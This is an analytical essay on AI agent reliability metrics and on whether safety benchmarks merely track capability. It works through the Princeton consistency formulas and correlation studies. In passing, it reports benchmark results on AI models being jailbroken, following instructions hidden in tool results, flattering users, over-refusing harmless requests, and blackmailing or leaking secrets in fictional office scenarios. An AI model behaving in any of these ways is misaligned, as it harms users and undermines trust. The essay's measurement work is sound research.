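# Designing reliability metrics for AI agents that do not simply track task accuracy

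## What would it mean for a reliability metric to be independent of accuracy?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt as a success or a failure. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run. Researchers usually summarize an agent's performance by its accuracy, or success rate, which is the share of all its runs on the benchmark that succeed.

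The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can change the result. To measure this variation, researchers run the agent several times on each task. K is the number of runs per task, and the per-task success rate, p, is the share of runs on a given task that succeed. If K is the same for every task, accuracy is the average of p over all tasks.

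Reliability metrics describe features of an agent's behavior other than accuracy, such as whether it does the same thing each time, handles a reworded instruction, or gives a useful warning when it is likely to fail. They require more runs and work, which is hard to justify if they only repeat what accuracy already shows.

Three imaginary agents make the problem concrete:

- Agent A succeeds 60% of the time on every task.
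- Agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest.
- Agent C succeeds 90% of the time on every task.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, B succeeds in 300 of its 500 runs and A in about 300. Both have an accuracy of 60%, and no amount of further testing would pull the two figures apart. The agents would still be very different to work with. B's owner can find the 40 tasks that it fails, give those to someone else and leave B alone with the other 60. A's owner can make no such list. If A tries one task five times, there is an 8% chance that all five runs succeed and a 99% chance that at least one does. (That second number is good news for an owner who can check the results and retry. Retrying does nothing for B.)

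In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast, also at 60% accuracy, to explain why they measure consistency separately. In *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy is about the rate of failures, while reliability is about their nature.

### The Princeton framework

The paper came out of Princeton University in February 2026, and the researchers revised it in June for ICML, a machine learning conference. They surveyed how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge whether a system is dependable, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely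 to fail, and safety is how severe the consequences are when it fails. The researchers turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end in the same result |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
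| Consistency | Resource | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives tool failures, such as timeouts |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives changes of format or interface |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the frequency of success |
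| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the outcome of each run |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent stays within set rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the damage is when things go wrong |

Two methods are supposed to keep accuracy out of these scores. Outcome consistency is normalized by dividing the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at the same success rate. Each robustness metric is a ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to accuracy under normal ones, so a drop from 90% to 81% and a drop from 60% to 54% both score 0.9.

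The paper also mentions conditioning, which means computing a metric only on the cases where it makes sense. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the project's online dashboard, compares action sequences only between successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. It averages harm severity only over tasks in which the agent broke a rule. The choice of what to condition on isn't settled, since the first version of the paper describes resource consistency as limited to successful runs, while the dashboard computes it regardless of outcome. Some of the twelve metrics aren't protected in this way. The Brier score, for example, averages the squared gaps between confidence and outcome without adjusting for how often the agent succeeds.

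Engineers have traditionally defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. For an agent with a fixed set of tasks, that is very nearly accuracy, so trying to separate the two would sound odd. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the classical definition needs an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet. They offer their metrics as a "working operationalization", not a new definition. This seems fair, but it means that the formulas have to separate reliability from accuracy, because the word "reliability" doesn't guarantee that separation.

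### Three things "independent" can mean

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". Other papers use the word "orthogonal" instead, but loosely. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it to describe whether agents succeed in the same way each time, as opposed to whether they succeed at all, yet cites earlier work in which inconsistency predicted failure. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists "three orthogonal dimensions" of reliability, then adds that they "interact in complex ways". It measures consistency as the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, which can never be higher than accuracy.

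At least three different claims are in play here.

Two quantities are **variation independent** if any possible value of one can occur with any possible value of the other. A reliability metric is variation independent of accuracy if every score is attainable at every accuracy strictly between 0 and 1. *Marginal Models* (Rudas and Bergsma, 2023) shows what goes wrong without this property, using an invented medical trial. Among men, 20 of 100 treated patients have a good outcome, compared with 10 of 100 untreated patients. Among women, 60 of 100 treated patients do, compared with 40 of 100 untreated patients. The treatment adds 10 percentage points for men and 20 for women, so it looks twice as effective for women.

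But only 30 men had a good outcome, so the difference between the two groups of men could not have been larger than 30 points. Among women, 100 had a good outcome, and the difference could have reached 100 points. The men's result is a third of its maximum and the women's is a fifth. The totals place no limit on the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a good outcome with treatment by the odds without it. It is 2.25 for both sexes.

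An agent's accuracy sets a minimum for its agreement rate, the chance that two runs of the same task end the same way. The minimum is 52% for an agent with 60% accuracy and 82% for one with 90% accuracy. Agent A, with 60% accuracy, has an agreement rate of 52% (36% both succeed plus 16% both fail). Agent C, with 90% accuracy, has an agreement rate of 82% (81% plus 1%). C looks much more consistent, but both agents are as inconsistent as their accuracy allows.

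A metric can be independent of accuracy in the sense that there is **no correlation across real models**. Within some set of existing models, scores on the metric neither rise nor fall with accuracy. Whether this holds depends on which models a researcher picks and how their developers trained them, so the result could change from one year's models to the next.

A reliability metric can correlate with accuracy even when its definition does not require it to. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) collected 8,000 runs from four models and counted the different action sequences that a model produced when it repeated a task. An agent can take the same actions and make the same mistake every time, so a low count is possible at any accuracy. Yet the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had the fewest sequences, and accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with one or two sequences, compared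 to 41–65% on tasks with four or more. Some of this accuracy gap is due to difficulty, since a hard question can make an agent both vary its actions and fail. Among easy questions alone, the gap was 16.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5.

A reliability metric can be independent of accuracy in the sense that it adds information. It predicts something that accuracy does not, such as whether a success will repeat or whether a failure will do damage. Psychologists call this property incremental validity when they compare a new test with an existing one. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent probably cares most about this kind of independence.

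Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. The examples below are invented, and "correlation" means linear correlation, where 0 is no linear relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

| Metric and agents | Accuracy | Score | Variation independent? | Correlation | Adds information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its failures that an agent flags; four agents | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | Yes | 1 | No |
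| Agreement rate; three agents, each with the same p on every task | 20%, 50%, 80% | 68%, 50%, 68% | No | 0 | No |
| Chance that two runs of a task both succeed; agents A, B and C | 60%, 60%, 90% | 36%, 60%, 81% | No | 0.85 | Yes |

In the first row, an agent with any accuracy could flag any share of its failures. For these four agents, the score happens to equal twice the accuracy minus 80 points, so anyone who knows their accuracies can work out their scores. The same metric might be very informative for other agents.

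The second row shows that a metric can have zero correlation with accuracy and still depend on it completely. For agents of this type, accuracy determines the agreement rate, but the rate falls as accuracy climbs to 50% and then rises again, so a straight line through the three points is flat.

The metric in the third row is the *ReliabilityBench* measure with k set to 2. It cannot exceed accuracy, and it correlates strongly with accuracy across the three agents, but it differs between A and B. Dividing it by accuracy gives the chance that a success will repeat, which is 60% for A, 100% for B and 90% for C. Accuracy alone would give the same forecast for A and B.

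The Princeton paper uses more than one of these meanings. Its statement that better capability "does not automatically improve reliability" fits variation independence best, but the paper also argues that reliability carries information that accuracy lacks. Neither claim requires zero correlation across models, so finding a correlation would not refute them. The paper's finding that reliability improved little while accuracy rose also doesn't establish that the formulas do not depend on accuracy.

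### What happens at 100%

All three kinds of independence stop applying at perfect accuracy, at least for metrics that use only successes and failures under normal conditions. Every per-task success rate is then 1, so the agreement rate can take only one value. Correlation with accuracy can't be computed for a group of perfect models because their accuracies don't differ. There are also no failures for a metric to provide information about. Some formulas become undefined. Discrimination compares successes with failures, so it needs at least one of each. The maximum variance in the outcome consistency formula is zero, so Rabanser and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it. Much the same happens at 0% accuracy, where an agent is perfectly consistent because it always fails, and its robustness ratios have a denominator of zero.

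Accuracy constrains reliability metrics well before it reaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, the agreement rate has to lie between 98% and 100%. One of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study has 26 customer-service tasks, each run five times. An agent with 99% accuracy would fail once or twice in those 130 runs, which is too few failures to show much about how it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the effect in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Its accuracy on easy questions was above 90% whether or not its actions were consistent, while the other three models showed a gap between the two cases.

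Rabanser and colleagues raise the objection that a perfect agent is automatically reliable, so developers can work on capability and reliability will follow without being measured. They agree that perfect accuracy guarantees reliability, and compare this to fairness in machine learning, where a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more of them for one group than for another. But they call the point "practically vacuous" because frontier models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. When agents are imperfect, two with the same accuracy can still differ in the way that A and B do.

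I would put the weight on that last argument, since how far models are from perfect changes with every release.

The paper also arguably concedes too much about the limit of perfect accuracy. Perfect accuracy under normal conditions guarantees consistent outcomes, but not robustness, calibration or compliance. An agent could succeed on every run of a benchmark and still report 50% confidence each time, which is terrible calibration. It could fail as soon as someone rewords the tasks. It could also reach the right result by a forbidden route, as in the paper's example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check.

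If an agent is accurate enough, its owner may be able to tolerate the remaining failures, however unpredictable they are. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability stops mattering only when accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. For an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, 99% accuracy means ten failures a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one about every hundred days. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach this range, partly because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The threshold also depends on the job. Ten failures a day may be acceptable from a writing assistant whose user reads every draft, but may be too many for an agent that issues refunds.

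## How closely do safety benchmarks track general capability?

Finding out whether a reliability metric is correlated with accuracy across real models requires testing many models. So far researchers have done this mostly for safety benchmarks, which test language models for problems such as biased answers, false statements and willingness to help criminals. Safety benchmarks raise the same doubt as reliability metrics, because developers present a good score as evidence of something other than skill when it may only reflect skill.

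Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of this question in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. If larger models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can train a larger model and announce that it is safer.

### How the study worked

The researchers first needed a single number for each model's capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense). They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

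Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is called the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score. The scores run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The component captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

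Finally, Ren and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%.

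They also repeated the comparison using training compute instead of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate. This is a useful check because compute doesn't depend on which 12 benchmarks were chosen. They estimated compute as six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations.

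The researchers offer two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat any correlation below 40% as low, which is a convention. At a correlation of 40%, capability accounts for 16% of the variance in the safety ranking.

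The 67.5% figure is a slightly misleading baseline because it compares single benchmarks with each other, while the study compares each safety benchmark with a combination of 12. Combining benchmarks averages out some of their quirks. If every pair of capability benchmarks correlated at exactly 67.5%, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%, of the variance, very close to the study's result. A thirteenth capability benchmark of the same kind would then correlate with the combined score at 0.675 / √0.70, or about 81%. So a safety benchmark would need a correlation of roughly 80% to track the combined score as closely as another capability benchmark would.

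### The results

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and rewordings | 65.5% | 69.2% |
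| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found by computer search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
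| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. The list of safety benchmarks includes GPQA because researchers use its questions to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do.

By the authors' count, around half of the safety benchmarks track capability closely. ETHICS and TruthfulQA sit right where a thirteenth capability benchmark would.

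AdvGLUE adds typos and rewordings to ordinary language tasks. The researchers also ran the original tasks and found that scores on them had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so the changes did not make the benchmark any less correlated with capability.

 The lesson carries over to robustness metrics: accuracy on altered tasks can be little more than accuracy.

### Knowledge, behavior and attacks

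Ren and colleagues observe that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on benchmarks of behavioral tendencies do not. For example, a model can learn that flattery is a fault and still flatter users. They also observe that, among attacks, performance on fixed collections of altered questions rises with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks does not. Image classifiers show a similar split. Accuracy on a fixed set of naturally confusing photographs has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, compared with −41.8% for resistance to distortions that an attacker computes against the classifier itself.

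The contrast between static and adaptive attacks doesn't quite fit the language results, because the human jailbreaks are a fixed set of 1,405 templates and the other two jailbreak collections are transfer attacks, developed on some models and reused on others. The results more likely differ because a model passes AdvGLUE by answering correctly but passes a jailbreak test by refusing to answer.

The researchers warn against relying on such patterns. For most areas of safety, they give plausible arguments both for and against a link with capability. A very intelligent system shouldn't fall for trivial tricks, so robustness ought to rise with capability. But intelligent people are no more resistant to poison than anyone else, so perhaps robustness ought not to rise. The data support each argument on some benchmarks, and the correlation can differ even between two halves of the same benchmark.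 BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short scenes, and its correlation with capability is 76.8% when the scene contains the answer and −37.3% when it does not. The researchers advise measuring the correlation for every benchmark and publishing the two together.

They also describe the MACHIAVELLI correlation of −49.9% as low, which makes sense as a test for safetywashing, because training a larger model won't improve such a score, but less sense as a test of independence from capability. A correlation of −66.8% predicts sycophancy from capability just as well as +66.8% would. By that standard WMDP, with its reversed score, is the least independent benchmark in the table. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect negative values: GPT-5 can be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful designs that GPT-2 cannot.

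### How much 26 models can show

With 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 68%. The interval for the GCG result runs from about −60% to 12%, so the true correlation could easily be zero. The high correlations are more certain, since an interval around 82% stays above 60%.

The models are also related, since eight of the 26 belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, and the whole set comes from eight developers. Models in a family share training data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models, and the real intervals are wider. The 26 models also range from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. Over such a range, almost any measure that improves with size will correlate strongly with general capability, even if it barely differs between two models a customer might choose between.

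The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can change in size, or even in sign, depending on which models are tested. For human jailbreaks, it is −31.4% among chat models and −79.2% among base models. For the ambiguous half of BBQ, it is −37.3% among chat models and 30.8% among base models. Assistant training evidently changes how safety relates to capability.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Among their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score. The correlation fell to 0.16 after they added models to reach a total of 20.

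A rank correlation also does not show how much the scores differ. Ren and colleagues note that MACHIAVELLI scores vary little between models, so the benchmark's correlation of −49.9% reflects the ordering of nearly equal scores. They suggest also looking at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises.

### Correlated, or measuring the same thing?

Two benchmarks can correlate because they measure the same trait. They can also correlate because a developer with a large budget can afford both more compute and more safety training, so capability and safety would rise together even though they are separate traits. The format of the tests can also affect the correlation.

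Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks, after dropping four that no longer separated good models from average ones and four on which scores depended on formatting. Besides comparing rankings, they analyzed answers to individual questions with a standard statistical model from educational testing. It gives the probability that AI model *m* answers question *i* correctly as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the AI model's ability and b is the question's difficulty.

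For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted whether held-out answers were correct. If separate abilities predict no better, one trait is enough to explain both benchmarks. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a random incorrect one.

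| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behavior and capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal is the habit of turning down harmless requests. The ethics result supports the 2024 finding with stronger evidence than a correlation between rankings, because one ability explains an ethics test and a capability test as well as it explains two capability tests. (For unsafe behavior, the researchers had to reverse the scores first, as the relationship is strongly negative.)

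In the same study, two benchmarks rank models similarly without measuring the same thing. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, have a rank correlation of 0.57, but modeling them with separate abilities instead of a shared one improves prediction by 0.063, as much as it does for refusal and over-refusal.

Desai and colleagues also found that format often mattered more than subject. Benchmarks on which another language model marks free-text answers correlated with each other, whatever they were supposed to test, and a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests. Some of the gap between knowledge tests and jailbreak tests in the 2024 results may therefore come from how researchers mark them. But marking can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also relies on a language model as judge and correlates with capability at 78.7%.

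### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The evidence for a general capability score is fairly good. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90%, for five benchmarks and 19 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses, one that found 65.6% and one of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The share depends on which tests and models are included. Performance on specific skills can also be nearly unrelated. In the analysis that found 90%, the correlation between a coding benchmark and a hard knowledge benchmark was only 0.04.

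Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and repeated the analysis on each half. In both halves, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The difference in correlation is small, at 0.04 for the older models and 0.06 for the newer ones, so the result reflects weak agreement among different kinds of safety benchmark as much as strong agreement with capability. The newer half includes many small open models, such as Falcon3 1B, so it is less informative about the most capable systems.

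Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A typical question mentions that Maria and John both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Of the bias benchmarks the same researchers looked for in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found only BBQ.

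Later measurements did not reproduce the negative correlation for jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 after expanding the set to 41. Their jailbreaks differed from the earlier ones, and the difference between their two figures could be due to chance, but neither figure suggests that more capable models are now easier to jailbreak.

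### Safety benchmarks for agents

The correlation with general capability varies across agent benchmarks. The table below draws on Wang and colleagues, who measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. The values for InjecAgent and AgentHarm were calculated from the scores they published for 18 models and the GPQA results that developers reported.

| Test | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
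| τ²-bench | Success at customer-service tasks | 0.60 |
| R-Judge | Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 (MMLU) |
| R-Judge | Share of harmless records passed | 0.16 (MMLU) |
| InjecAgent | Resisting instructions hidden in tool results | 0.29 (GPQA) |
| AgentHarm | Not completing harmful tasks | 0.12 (GPQA) |
| Fictional office scenarios | Not blackmailing anyone or leaking secrets | −0.44, or −0.16 with 40 models |

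R-Judge appears twice because how closely it tracks general capability depends on the scoring formula. Average accuracy includes credit for recognizing dangerous records, which takes skill. A model can classify every harmless record correctly by labeling all records safe.

In some of these tests, a model's safety score seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for the office scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. After adjusting for capability, the researchers still found sizable differences in safety between developers. This suggests that training choices can change safety scores independently of capability, although each developer had only a few models in the sample.

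*LPS-Bench* (2026) is an exception to the low correlations. It tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, and models that followed instructions better also behaved more safely, even when failed executions were excluded. *AcademiClaw* (2026) reports that safety and task quality are nearly independent, with correlations below 0.29 for all six of its models. But those correlations appear to be calculated across tasks within each model. If so, they show that a model was not much safer on the tasks it did well, but they don't measure whether better models are safer.

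Low correlations for agents may also arise because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can score well through incompetence. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to expose this. It uses 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap could do harm, such as a payment page that appears when the user has only asked to download a song. On that page, an agent can act safely by asking the user, act unsafely by paying, or do something irrelevant like tapping elsewhere.

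AutoGLM 9B, one of eight phone agents tested, avoided unsafe actions in 90.5% of cases, but this includes the 71.5% in which it did nothing relevant. It took the safe action in only 19.0%. Across the eight agents, success at ordinary phone tasks had a correlation of 0.906 with how often an agent did something relevant and 0.239 with how often those relevant actions were safe.

A correlation near zero can also mislead. In the scores that Tang and colleagues published, the share of moments without an unsafe action has almost no correlation with ordinary task success (−0.01). That share combines moments with safe actions and moments with irrelevant ones. Agents with higher task success tend to take safe actions more often (a correlation of 0.62) and irrelevant actions less often, so the two trends cancel out. Eight agents are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely, but the same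 cancellation could happen with any number of agents.

Most safety benchmarks for AI agents don't collect the data needed to tell whether safety scores track general capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 40 of these benchmarks and found that 24 record only unsafe behavior, not whether the agent could do useful work. None of the 40 had robustness and reliability as its main subject, so evidence on whether reliability metrics track capability has to come from studies of those metrics.

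## Does dividing by the maximum variance separate consistency from accuracy?

Anyone can check the Princeton metric for outcome consistency by hand, because its only input is a list of successes and failures for each task. The researchers normalize the variance between runs so that an agent's success rate doesn't determine its score. They have published two formulas for this, but accuracy still affects the score under both.

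If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean across runs is the success rate, p. The successes make up a share p of the runs and are each 1 − p from the mean, while the failures make up a share 1 − p and are each p from the mean. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

The variance depends only on the success rate, p. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.16 when p is 80% and 0.0099 when p is 99%. Agent A, which succeeds 60% of the time on every task, has a variance of 0.24, and Agent C, which succeeds 90% of the time, has a variance of 0.09. Ranking agents by raw variance would put C well ahead of A just because C is more accurate.

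### The first formula

The first version of the Princeton paper tried to remove this effect one task at a time. If p̂ is the success rate observed over K runs of a task, the task's score was

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

where s² is the sample variance. (This leaves out the tiny constant in the denominator, which makes no practical difference to tasks with mixed results.) The sample variance adds up the squared distances from the mean and divides by K − 1 instead of K. Statisticians use it to estimate the variance of a larger population, because a few observations tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the true one.

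When each run is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the squared distances from the mean add up to K × p̂(1 − p̂). The sample variance is therefore K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂), and dividing it by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves K/(K − 1), which depends only on the number of runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results has a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25.

The paper's example of inconsistency is an airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. If approval is correct, p̂ is 0.6, the squared distances sum to 1.2, and the sample variance is 0.30. Dividing this by the denominator of 0.24 gives 1.25. An agent that approved the refund only once would have a sample variance of 0.20 and a denominator of 0.16, so the ratio would again be 1.25.

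| Successes in five runs | Sample variance | p̂(1 − p̂) | First formula | After clipping | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to Princeton University's methodology page, the dashboard clips the result to between 0 and 1, so readers never saw the negative scores. After clipping, a task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 otherwise, so the average over tasks is the share of tasks with unanimous results.

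The published τ-bench scores fit this. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the study's 26 customer-service tasks, all 13 agents' outcome scores are whole numbers of tasks divided by 26, rounded to two decimals. The highest, 0.77, is 20 tasks out of 26, and the lowest, 0.31, is 8. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and working with files. Multiples of 1/165 are less than 0.01 apart, so any two-decimal score would fit the same pattern, and the scores in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* can't be used to test it.

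A count of unanimous tasks still carries some information. Two of the agents on the customer-service tasks had accuracies of 59.2% and 65.4%, yet the first had unanimous results on 17 tasks and the second on only 8. These real agents differ in roughly the way A and B do. The revised formula gives a mixed task a score between 0.04 and 0.36, so the first agent would score between 0.67 and 0.78 and the second between 0.34 and 0.56, which keeps them in the same order.

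But the count also treats an agent that fails once in five runs the same as one that fails about half the time, and it depends heavily on the number of runs. Agent C has unanimous results on about 59% of tasks with five runs, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. More runs would push its score towards zero even if the agent stayed the same. The count depends on accuracy too, since Agent A would have unanimous results on only 9% of tasks with five runs.

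### The correction

Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently reported the mistake. In the paper's final version, released in June 2026, each task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and outcome consistency is the average of these scores. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, credits the four readers and explains the new formula.

This formula also starts from a variance, in this case the population variance, which divides the sum of the squared distances by K and so equals p̂(1 − p̂). The formula divides this variance by 0.25, the largest variance any success rate can produce, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is therefore 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), or (2p̂ − 1)².

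The Princeton researchers attribute the mistake to the sample variance, which overstates the observed spread by a factor of K/(K − 1). That explains the negative scores, but not why every mixed task got the same score. The smooth scale comes from the new denominator. If the researchers had switched to the population variance but kept the old denominator, they would have divided p̂(1 − p̂) by itself. Every mixed task would have scored exactly 0 without clipping, and the published numbers would have been the same.

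The new denominator is a fixed number, so the formula no longer adjusts for the success rate. The revised paper's table of metrics gives the fixed value of 0.25, but its appendix still describes dividing by "the maximum possible variance at a given accuracy level" as the step that isolates inconsistency from capability. That was the idea behind the first formula, which the researchers had to abandon.

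### Why the idea works for ratings

Psychologists have had the same problem when asking people to rate feelings such as happiness from 0 to 100. Someone who averages 95 has much less room to vary than someone who averages 50. In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues describe variability on such scales as "severely confounded with the mean" and judge that none of the earlier remedies is sufficient or generic. Their relative variability index divides the observed variability by the maximum possible for the same mean.

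In a mathematical supplement, Mestdagh (2017) derives that maximum for several measures, including the variance, the range and the typical change from one rating to the next. The maximum variance follows from the fact that a rating x between 0 and 100 has a square of at most 100x. If the mean rating is m, the mean of the squares is at most 100m, so the variance is at most 100m − m², or m(100 − m). The variance reaches this maximum only when every rating is 0 or 100.

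Suppose an agent gets partial credit, from 0 to 100, on five runs of a task and averages 60. The maximum variance for that average is 60 × 40 = 2,400. Five scores of 60 have a variance of 0. Scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 have a variance of 200, about 8% of the maximum, and scores of 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100 reach the maximum. The index differs across the three cases even though the mean is the same.

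The index can't measure consistency when runs are scored only as success or failure, because every result is at one end of the scale and the variance is always the maximum possible for that mean. Both benchmarks Princeton used score runs this way. GAIA compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and τ-bench checks whether the agent left the customer database in the right state. Dividing by each task's maximum variance could have worked only if the benchmarks had given partial credit.

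Even with partial credit, the index gives odd results near the ends of the scale. An agent that scores 100 on four runs and 95 on the fifth has an average of 99. No other five scores with that average vary more, because all five missing points are in one run. The index would therefore rate this agent as variable as possible, although most owners would be very happy with it. Health economists disagree about a similar choice when they measure inequality in outcomes with fixed limits. Some divide an index by its maximum for the given mean, while others prefer absolute measures.

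### The floor under the revised score

The revised formula gives A a score of (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 and C a score of 0.64. B, for which p is always 0 or 1, scores 1, so the metric separates it from A. But the scores of A and C differ by 0.60, even though both are as inconsistent as their accuracies allow.

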